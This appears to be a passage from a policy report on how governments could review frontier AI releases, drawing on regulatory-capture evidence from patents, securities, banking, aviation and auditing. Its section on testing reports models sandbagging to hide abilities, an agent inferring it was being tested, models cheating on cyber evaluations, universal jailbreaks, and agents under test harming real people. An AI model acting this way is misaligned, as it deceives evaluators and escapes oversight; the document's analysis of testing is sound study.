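| Very committed testers (*k* = 3) search, and a neutral reviewer (*k* = 1) sets the restriction | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

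Very committed testers nearly always find the hazard, but without a reviewer they restrict the model so severely that the principal would have been better off not using them. With a neutral reviewer, they search less hard because they know the result will disappoint them. They still find the hazard half the time, and the restriction is then the one the principal wants.

The best reviewer in Bubb and Warren's model is slightly stricter than the principal rather than neutral, because a stricter reviewer encourages the testers to search harder. In this example the ideal reviewer has a *k* of about 1.27, which raises the expected value from 0.25 to 0.28.

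Bubb and Warren illustrate the idea with the early EPA. President Nixon's advisers wanted an agency devoted only to pollution, fearing that a larger department would give in to the better-organised developers of natural resources. The EPA's first head, William Ruckelshaus, enforced the law aggressively. In 1971 the White House budget office began to review the agency's rules, and the EPA's air quality guidelines became more flexible. The story fits the model, though they do not claim to have tested it against other explanations.

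The arrangement depends on the testers telling the reviewer what they know. Bubb and Warren show that testers may hide information if their views differ too much from the reviewer's. For example, testers who want a hold might leave out that an attack works only against a rare and outdated system. A generalist reviewer who cannot rerun the test would not notice the omission.

It also depends on testers wanting to find hazards. In the example, testers with a *k* of 0.5 or less gain nothing from a find that leads to a strictness of 1, so they do not search. If developers had captured the testers, perhaps through the prospect of jobs, even a perfectly neutral reviewer would receive no hazards to review.

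### Decisions that never reach the reviewer

Livermore and Revesz find much the same defect in OIRA and call it a basic flaw. OIRA examines the rules that agencies propose but pays little attention to the ones they fail to propose. An industry that has captured an agency will often want delay or no rule at all. OIRA can therefore correct excessive regulation but tends to miss insufficient regulation, which biases its review toward less regulation even if its staff have no such preference.

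Anyone can petition a federal agency to make a rule. Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, propose that OIRA examine petitions that agencies have denied or left to languish. Reviewing only these petitions would keep OIRA's task manageable and draw on what people outside government know. Agencies would still set their own priorities, because OIRA could not look for new subjects to regulate.

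In a release review, inaction means clearing a model or deciding that it does not need testing. A generalist office that heard only developers' appeals against holds would correct some needless holds but never review a wrongful clearance. Petitions against these decisions could come from a hospital association, an independent researcher who had found a jailbreak, or a tester whose advice the review body's leaders had overruled. Competitors would also petition, some only to delay a rival, so the office would need the power to dismiss petitions without evidence.

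Livermore and Revesz also favour reviewing old rules, because an industry that had obtained a favourable rule would then have to keep investing to protect it, making capture less profitable. They add that the Obama administration's review programme concentrated on cutting costs and should also have looked for added benefits.

For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the equivalent would be a fresh review every six months or so. In the formula above, each decision would be worth less to the developer, but there would be more of them, so the total might not change. A second review is a much better safeguard if a different reviewer does it, because a reviewer the developer had already won over would clear the model again.

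### Officials who move between agencies and the centre

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer proposed a small corps of civil servants who would rotate over their careers through health and environmental regulators, Congress and OMB. Some would then work in a central group with authority to set priorities across the agencies. Breyer was less worried about capture than about inconsistency, such as spending enormous sums to remove the last traces of one hazard while neglecting a larger one.

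His officials would not fit neatly on either side of the argument about generalists, because they would have seen from the inside how an agency produces its technical findings but would handle many kinds of cases at the centre. They would also owe their promotions to the corps, so a friendly developer would have less to offer them.

Rotation alone offers limited protection when the stakes are this high. In the first example, courting a reviewer on the narrow body earned the developer $39.7 million a year. If reviewers leave after two years and the developer needs the first year to gain a newcomer's trust, it still earns an average of $19.7 million a year. Rotation's effect on careers is probably more valuable. A reviewer who means to stay in government and whose next post is at the drug regulator has little reason to please an AI company.

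The arrangement also has drawbacks. Reviewers would leave at about the time they had learned to judge the tests, which is a serious loss in a field where new models appear every few months. Someone must also assign the good postings. If the president's staff did so, they could reward officials who had cleared a favoured company's model, which would leave the corps more exposed to politicians than to developers.

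## What specialist reviewers add, and when they favour the firms they review

Someone has to find out what a frontier model can do before anyone decides whether to release it. That takes specialist staff, and most people with the necessary skills work for AI developers or could get a job with one. The reviewers best able to find hazards may therefore have the strongest career incentive to overlook them.

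### Inside a test of hacking ability

UK AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published in spring 2026, is a good example of the work. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute used 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, including breaking codes, attacking websites and taking finished programs apart to see how they work. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. The testers also used cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish.

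A good statistician who knew nothing about AI could check part of this. On a set of 35 tasks, for example, the difference between 71.4 and 68.6 per cent is a single task, which is too little to show that one model is better at hacking. The statistician could also point out that repeated failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even at a success rate of 3 per cent per attempt, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

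These calculations take the attempts as given, but most of the skill in testing lies in making the attempts good, which testers call elicitation. They write the model's instructions, connect it to hacking tools and build a scaffold, the surrounding software that feeds the results of each step back to the model. Better scaffolds consistently raise scores on UK AISI's cyber tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

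Testers also have to decide how much computation the model may use. UK AISI found that raising the limit changes the model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. One of its estimates, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might well pay for more tokens than that.

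The model may also behave differently under test. In December 2025 UK AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify them. A little further training on a correct solution did bring out the hidden ability, but that requires deeper access than an ordinary customer has. Keeping the test secret from the model is also hard. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps by itself, in an isolated test environment. Despite the precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

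Scores can also be too high. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that came across the answer in a stray file would get the same score as one that broke into the system, and only someone who read the log could tell the difference.

Testing safeguards has a similar difficulty, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker lacked skill. In February 2026 the institute described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests at once, against the best-defended systems. A reviewer who did not know of such techniques might have tried a few hundred phrasings by hand and declared the safeguards sound.

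Logs matter most when the model is an agent. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. Someone who checks only the booking may think the agent succeeded. Because an agent's log can be extremely long, evaluators increasingly use software to find the passages worth reading. They then have to judge whether the software has interpreted those passages correctly.

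| Step | What a generalist could check | What takes a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting full ability | Whether the testers stated the number of attempts and the computing limit | Whether a better scaffold would have turned failures into successes |
| Spotting changed behaviour under test | Whether the testers looked for it | Whether their method would have caught it |
| Judging safeguards | How long the testers tried, and how many attacks worked | Whether a skilled attacker would have tried something better |
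| Reading agents' logs | What share of the logs a person read | Whether an odd step was an error, a short cut or an attack |

Testing can be dangerous even when specialists do it. UK AISI gives models access to the open internet and switches off some of their safety filters to learn what they could do if misused. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* later disclosed that agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI is one of the best-equipped public testers in the world and still failed to contain its own test, so a new body with a few generalists and a contract for computing power should probably not attempt such tests.

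### Where the testers come from

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. She gives no figure for the last claim, but it is plausible because people learn to elicit a model's abilities mainly by working with frontier models, and few outsiders get unrestricted access to one.

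UK AISI therefore recruited from the laboratories. It reported that by February 2024 it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 researchers. Three months later it had more than 30. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had come from OpenAI. By 2025 the institute had over 100 technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, had a little over 125 employees that year, but many worked on innovation policy, legal questions or international relations and did not test models.

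Neither UK AISI nor the EU AI Office can match a developer's pay. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000. Around the same time, Anthropic offered research engineers base salaries of roughly $315,000 to $560,000, plus shares. The top of AISI's range was about three-fifths of Anthropic's minimum base salary. The AI Office hires many of its specialists on EU contract grades that start at a little over €4,000 a month.

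Some people accept the lower pay because they want to do public work, or because a government tester sees models from several competing companies. They can be hard to keep, however. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that about 88 per cent of people who joined an American banking regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. The best-educated left soonest. If the 17 testers in the earlier staffing example stayed for two years on average, the review body would have to replace eight or nine a year. Developers would supply many of the replacements and hire many of the leavers.

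### Leniency to win a job, or rigour to show skill

A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer can try to impress it by going easy on its models. But developers also need people who can find hazards before outsiders do, so the reviewer might do better by showing skill at finding them. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls the first the rent-seeking hypothesis and the second the human capital hypothesis. Researchers have found support for both.

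#### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides the clearest evidence of leniency. It links just over a million American patent applications, decided between 2001 and 2016, to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these firms are law firms, which file applications on behalf of inventors. The cover sheet of an examiner's letters prominently shows the filing firm's name and address, but often not the inventor's company.

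Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. The chance of a grant rose by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, when the average grant rate was 63 per cent.

Admiration for a firm's work could lead an examiner both to grant its applications and to join it later, but several results suggest this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The patent office distributes applications almost randomly within each specialised unit, so examiners could not pick a favourite firm's easy cases. The effect persisted when Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for each examiner's overall generosity and each firm's overall success. Departing examiners also favoured firms that had not hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did, by about 5 percentage points in the strictest comparison. They were more generous to firms near their old universities,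 where they were more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed in government showed no such preference. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring.

The patents that examiners granted to their future employers were also worse, receiving 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not allege explicit deals, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern in the data.

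#### Lawyers at the securities regulator

DeHaan and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

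The study measured toughness in three ways: the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings took place alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher on all three. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. If those firms had been rewarding leniency, the lawyers they hired should have been less tough.

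Some results were weaker for such lawyers when they worked near the SEC's senior officials in Washington or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Future employers may have valued these lawyers' contacts more than their skill in court.

The study also covers enforcement only after the SEC has filed charges. The most valuable favour to a company would be never bringing a case, and the SEC does not publish data on cases it decides not to bring. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on the SEC's staff inconclusive.

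In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the results of lawyers who had joined the SEC from private law firms and those of other SEC lawyers. This is mildly encouraging for a review body that has to recruit from developers, although a former law firm with many clients is a weaker tie than a laboratory in which a reviewer may still own shares.

#### Bank supervisors and drug reviewers

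Lucca and colleagues collected the online career histories of about 34,000 people who had worked for an American banking regulator, and found that more left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. The researchers reasoned that fewer would leave at those times if supervisors were trading leniency for jobs. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* covers a wider range of regulators and contains a similar result. Companies appoint 10 to 29 per cent more former regulators when the rules that apply to those companies become considerably more restrictive.

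Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulators learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge, which they call regulatory schooling. This would give staff little reason to be lenient, but some reason to prefer complicated rules. A model tester might likewise favour an elaborate test that only former testers know how to prepare for. Lucca and colleagues admit that their evidence is crude. Data on total staff flows cannot rule out favours to particular banks, and they did not measure whether the rules became more complex.

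The evidence on drug regulation is mostly about where reviewers work after they leave the regulator. A 2016 study in the *BMJ* by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 people who had reviewed medicines for cancer and blood disorders at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. The study shows that reviewers had an incentive to favour companies that might later hire them, but not whether any did, because it did not compare the decisions of those who left with those of reviewers who stayed.

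#### What separates the cases

Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Tabakovic and Wollmann could match a single decision to the firm that later hired the person who made it. A favour to one firm would barely show in totals for a whole state or agency.

The jobs also differ. An SEC lawyer works against an opponent, often in public, so law firms can see who is good at it. Outsiders can't easily tell how rigorous a patent examiner is, but the filing firm knows who granted its application. Supervisors are supposed to check each examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their approval as mostly a rubber stamp. Leniency therefore seems most likely when a prospective employer wants a favourable decision, nobody else can see the quality of the reviewer's work, and nobody effectively checks it.

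In a release review, the prospect of a job with a developer could either encourage or discourage a tester from reporting a hazard. Suppose that a tester finds a serious hazard in one developer's model and that five developers, including that one, might offer the tester a job. Reporting the hazard annoys the model's developer, whose chance of making an offer falls by 10 percentage points. If the review body publishes the finding under the tester's name, each of the other four becomes 3 points more likely to make an offer, a total of 12 points, so the tester gains slightly from reporting. If the finding stays confidential, the other four never hear of it and the tester loses 10 points.

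These numbers are invented, and a developer might also want to hire a tester who exposed its model's flaws. Still, secrecy may weaken testers' incentive to be rigorous, even where it is needed to protect dangerous technical details. Publishing a short account of what the testers found, without the method, would preserve some of the reward for rigour.

### The same bank under two supervisors

Rigour also depends on whom a specialist works for. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) tests this using American banks with a state charter. Many of these banks alternate between a state and a federal supervisor, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient supervisor for a bad year. Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate the bank on the same scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

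Agarwal and colleagues studied these examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors issued 62 per cent of all downgrades and state supervisors issued the rest. State supervisors were also somewhat more likely to raise a rating, often reversing federal downgrades. The difference was greatest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

The evidence suggests that state supervisors were too lenient, although it does not prove that their leniency caused bank failures. Banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors, and a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if its state supervisor had been much more lenient than its federal one. Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that federal toughness reduced lending.

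The main reason seems to have been concern for the local economy. Where unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the difference between the supervisors was about 50% larger. A state official who fears for jobs has an understandable reason to give a bank more time, but hidden losses are most dangerous when the economy is struggling.

Expertise was only roughly equal. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving door as an explanation, because examiners in lenient states moved to financial firms less often. But they also treat such moves as a sign of good staff, so the rate of these moves may not fully separate staff quality from favours to firms.

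American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports state regulators' complaint that two of the study's four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the two federal supervisors in the comparison. That affiliation gave them a real interest in the result, but the fixed schedule limits how much their sympathies could have affected it.

The example of the banks suggests a risk in putting release testers in a ministry whose main task is to promote the national AI industry. Testers there might be just as skilled and have no interest in working for a developer, but still give the developer the benefit of the doubt because the ministry wants it to succeed.

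Pairing reviewers from different institutions may help, but how they divide the work matters. The banks' two supervisors used to examine every bank together, then began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues found that ratings became more lenient after the change, compared with those of similar banks under other regulators. Some banks also appear to have adjusted their accounts in the six months before a federal examination. If two governments took turns testing new versions of a model, the developer could save a doubtful feature for the more lenient government's turn. Joint testing would prevent that, and it is feasible, since UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

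### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists may rely on the manufacturer's. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft makers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Until 2009, the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing, and they reported directly to the agency. Boeing then began selecting and managing them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

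The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when it appeared too high. In the original design, MCAS needed readings from two kinds of sensor and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, and a false reading from one sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

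Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this session and that none told the agency. Another authorised employee asked colleagues in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger the system, but the design went ahead.

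Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It initially delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA engineers had reviewed the early, weaker version of MCAS and did not fully understand how much it had changed. The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about how MCAS worked.

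The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

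Boeing's engineers had more than enough knowledge to find the fault, and some of them came close. But Boeing controlled their pay and promotion, and it wanted the aircraft finished. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, their reward for reporting a hazard was probably negative. Boeing already employed them, so it did not need to offer future jobs in return for silence.

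The FAA also delegated because it was short of engineers, and it could not have stopped delegating without hiring hundreds more. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to resume approving each engineer who did the delegated work, and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those engineers.

A review body with 30 days and a dozen testers will be just as tempted to accept the developer's own tests. It could accept them for minor hazards and have its own staff test for the most dangerous ones, such as attacks on hospital networks. The FAA assessed MCAS before the manufacturer made it more powerful, and AI developers routinely keep training a model or give it new tools after outsiders have begun testing it. A clearance should therefore apply only to the version the reviewers tested, and the developer should have to report any later change that could increase the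 model's abilities.

### The audit inspections that KPMG knew about

Specialists can also help a firm without making a lenient decision. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Every year it samples each large firm's audits and keeps its selection secret until shortly before the inspection. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had done worse in recent inspections than its main competitors and wanted to improve.

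In 2015 KPMG hired one of the board's inspection leaders as a partner. He had copied confidential documents before leaving, and he soon told his new colleagues which of their audits the board planned to inspect. Another inspector sent him more material while seeking a job at KPMG, and then joined the firm too. A third, who was still at the board and also hoped to move to KPMG, passed on the lists of KPMG audits selected for inspection in 2016 and 2017.

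Early in 2016, KPMG partners used the list to recheck audits the firm had already signed, so the paperwork would be in better order when the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after a partner learned that one of her audits was on the new list and reported it within the firm. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice. Prosecutors criminally charged six people, three of whom had worked at the board. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC a penalty of $50 million, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

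The 2016 inspectors may have been entirely rigorous, but their results were still misleading because KPMG knew which audits they would see and had prepared those audits in advance. The case also complicates the benign version of the human capital hypothesis, because some of the knowledge KPMG hired people for was confidential.

Release reviews are at least as exposed, since their tests work only if the developer has not seen them. A developer with a leaked set of hacking tasks could train its model to refuse or fail them, making the model look safer than it was. It could also train the model to solve them if it wanted to advertise the model's usefulness for defending networks. Either result would be misleading even if the review body reported it honestly.

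A review body can make such leaks easier to detect by mixing old tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. Suppose a model solves 2 of 20 old tasks but 11 of 20 new ones. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the testers would have reason to suspect that the new tasks are easier than they thought or that someone has passed on the old ones. They should also limit how many colleagues, including those about to leave for a developer, can see the full set.

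## Choosing the legal form of the body and who pays for it

A tester's findings matter only if someone has the authority to act on them. In June and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind published plans for who should have that authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three want the United States to set the rules for a small class of frontier models, but they disagree about whether the government alone should have the final say. They also disagree about who should pay the testers, which may affect the results as much as who has the final say.

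### Government agencies with and without a veto

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Tests would be mandatory for every model above a threshold of computing power, and would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these risks. Either an agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing.

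The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is less definite. Its duties would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Each would publish a risk report every six months and regularly engage at least one independent evaluator to review it. These provisions don't require the evaluator to finish before a launch. Anthropic lists the power to block unsafe models as one option and suggests that policymakers could begin with something lighter.

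One of those options would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only on specific violations, for example if the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. Anthropic intends this to protect against arbitrary decisions, but it would make the evaluator the best target for capture. If a well-qualified evaluator with plenty of time reported no significant risk and the developer's own assessment agreed, the agency would have no ground to act, even if its engineers then discovered that the model could break into hospital networks.

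Requiring the agency to ask a court for a remedy, with temporary measures available in an emergency, seems safer. Federal judges have life tenure, so neither a developer nor a president can offer them much. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, however, so creating a separate commission would do little to prevent politicisation.

OpenAI prefers an agency without a veto. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI a permanent institution, funded by Congress and led by a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its own response. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper,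 OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that the proposal departs from a White House order issued the same week, which put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks.

OpenAI would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the agency was busiest. In the earlier staffing example, each model needed eight testers for a month, so a body with 17 testers could review only two models at once. If three arrived together, the third could be released without a review. Developers could cause such a shortage without influencing any reviewer, either by launching at the same time or by lobbying for a small agency budget. Khan would prefer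 a missed deadline to trigger a limited extension. She also calculates that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its reported funding.

Khan's other main concern is who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the developers and to use measurements they supply. Some of this is unavoidable, because the developers employ most of the experts. But even a neutral law can favour the industry if the industry decides which scores count as dangerous. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text.

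#### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission already has a power close to the one Amodei wants, although it does not clear models before launch. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able, through its AI Office, to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

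For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Suppose that launching three months early is worth $200 million, as in the earlier example. The fine alone would then deter an unlawful launch only if the developer saw at least a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. An order to withdraw the model could cost the developer much more.

The EU budget pays for the AI Office, so developers cannot threaten to withhold its funding. Its weak point is probably the Commission, which also promotes European AI and has to work with governments that want national champions.

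On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that a new regulator would enforce mandatory protections, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft legislation yet, and no threshold for which companies the law would cover. This division of roles would resemble Bubb and Warren's pairing of committed testers with a more neutral reviewer if the regulator had to consider the institute's findings.

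### FINRA and the supervisor above it

FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes rules for American brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It can also fine or expel members. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

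The SEC supervises nearly everything FINRA does. FINRA has to file its rule changes with the SEC, which must approve most of them. A broker that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers or withdraw its registration. On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still mentions concern about "composition drift", because public governors can acquire their own conflicts of interest.

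Requiring approval of the rules makes it harder for established brokers to use them to keep newcomers out, and the right to appeal helps small firms that their larger competitors dislike. Compulsory membership protects customers because a broker cannot avoid a strict rule by resigning.

The law may also require a supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not take such a drastic step on its own. If later courts agree, a private AI body could not hold a model unless a federal agency could review the hold.

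#### Hassabis's version

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a federally overseen standards body funded mostly by the industry. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would initially write the tests in consultation with developers, and later write them independently and keep them secret. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

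Hassabis says less about who would control the body. TechCentral describes a board with a majority of independent members, but in his own text he promises only a board that "includes" independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. An eleven-member board with four independent experts would fit that description, and the other seven members could outvote them.

The number of members also affects how much the body depends on each one. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so the average firm pays about 0.03 per cent of members' total contributions. If five AI developers shared the cost equally, each would pay 20 per cent. A FINRA examiner can antagonise a broker without worrying about next year's budget, but the head of an AI body would have to consider the budget before antagonising a developer, unless the law made contributions compulsory and fixed them for several years.

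The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examinations do not produce national security secrets, whereas an AI body would soon have findings that foreign spies wanted. The AI body might have to withhold results that FINRA could publish, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the board was protecting its funders.

The SEC would also bring little technical knowledge to supervising the AI body. According to Bloomberg's reporting, relayed by Fortune (2026), it would oversee both that body and FINRA. Its lawyers and accountants could check whether the AI body had followed its own rules and treated two developers alike, but they could not easily tell whether the body had chosen a weak test.

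#### The version without a supervisor

The plan for federal supervision then faltered. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the administration, and that by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to set up a standards body without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but reports did not explain how it would enforce them. OpenAI had publicly confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the body with the other two companies.

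This plan shares FINRA's industry backing but lacks the features that make FINRA hard for its members to control. A developer that disliked a result could leave. No agency would have to approve the standards, and a competitor that considered one unfair would have nobody to appeal to. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, believes comparable international bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

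Smaller companies worry instead about competition. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The accusation raises a question of competition law. When Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that such requests could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Both Gomez and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in the dispute. Common tests would probably do little harm to competition if any developer could take them on the same terms. An agreement on who may release what, and when, would be much more dangerous without a public supervisor.

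### Auditors with a public licence

Governments can also leave the testing to private auditors and regulate the auditors. California recently passed two such laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

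In November 2026 a panel of experts advised Governor Gavin Newsom to require testing by state-licensed auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Under its proposal, the state could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and state officials could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers, who would otherwise hire their own. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations.

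The panel included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who developed the idea of "regulatory markets" with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In such a market, the government sets the required outcome and licensed private regulators compete to achieve it. Amodei mentions this approach as one way to run his own scheme.

Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance, private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to join. Certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball thinks private bodies could adapt faster than an agency and would be less exposed to the many interest groups that a central regulator attracts.

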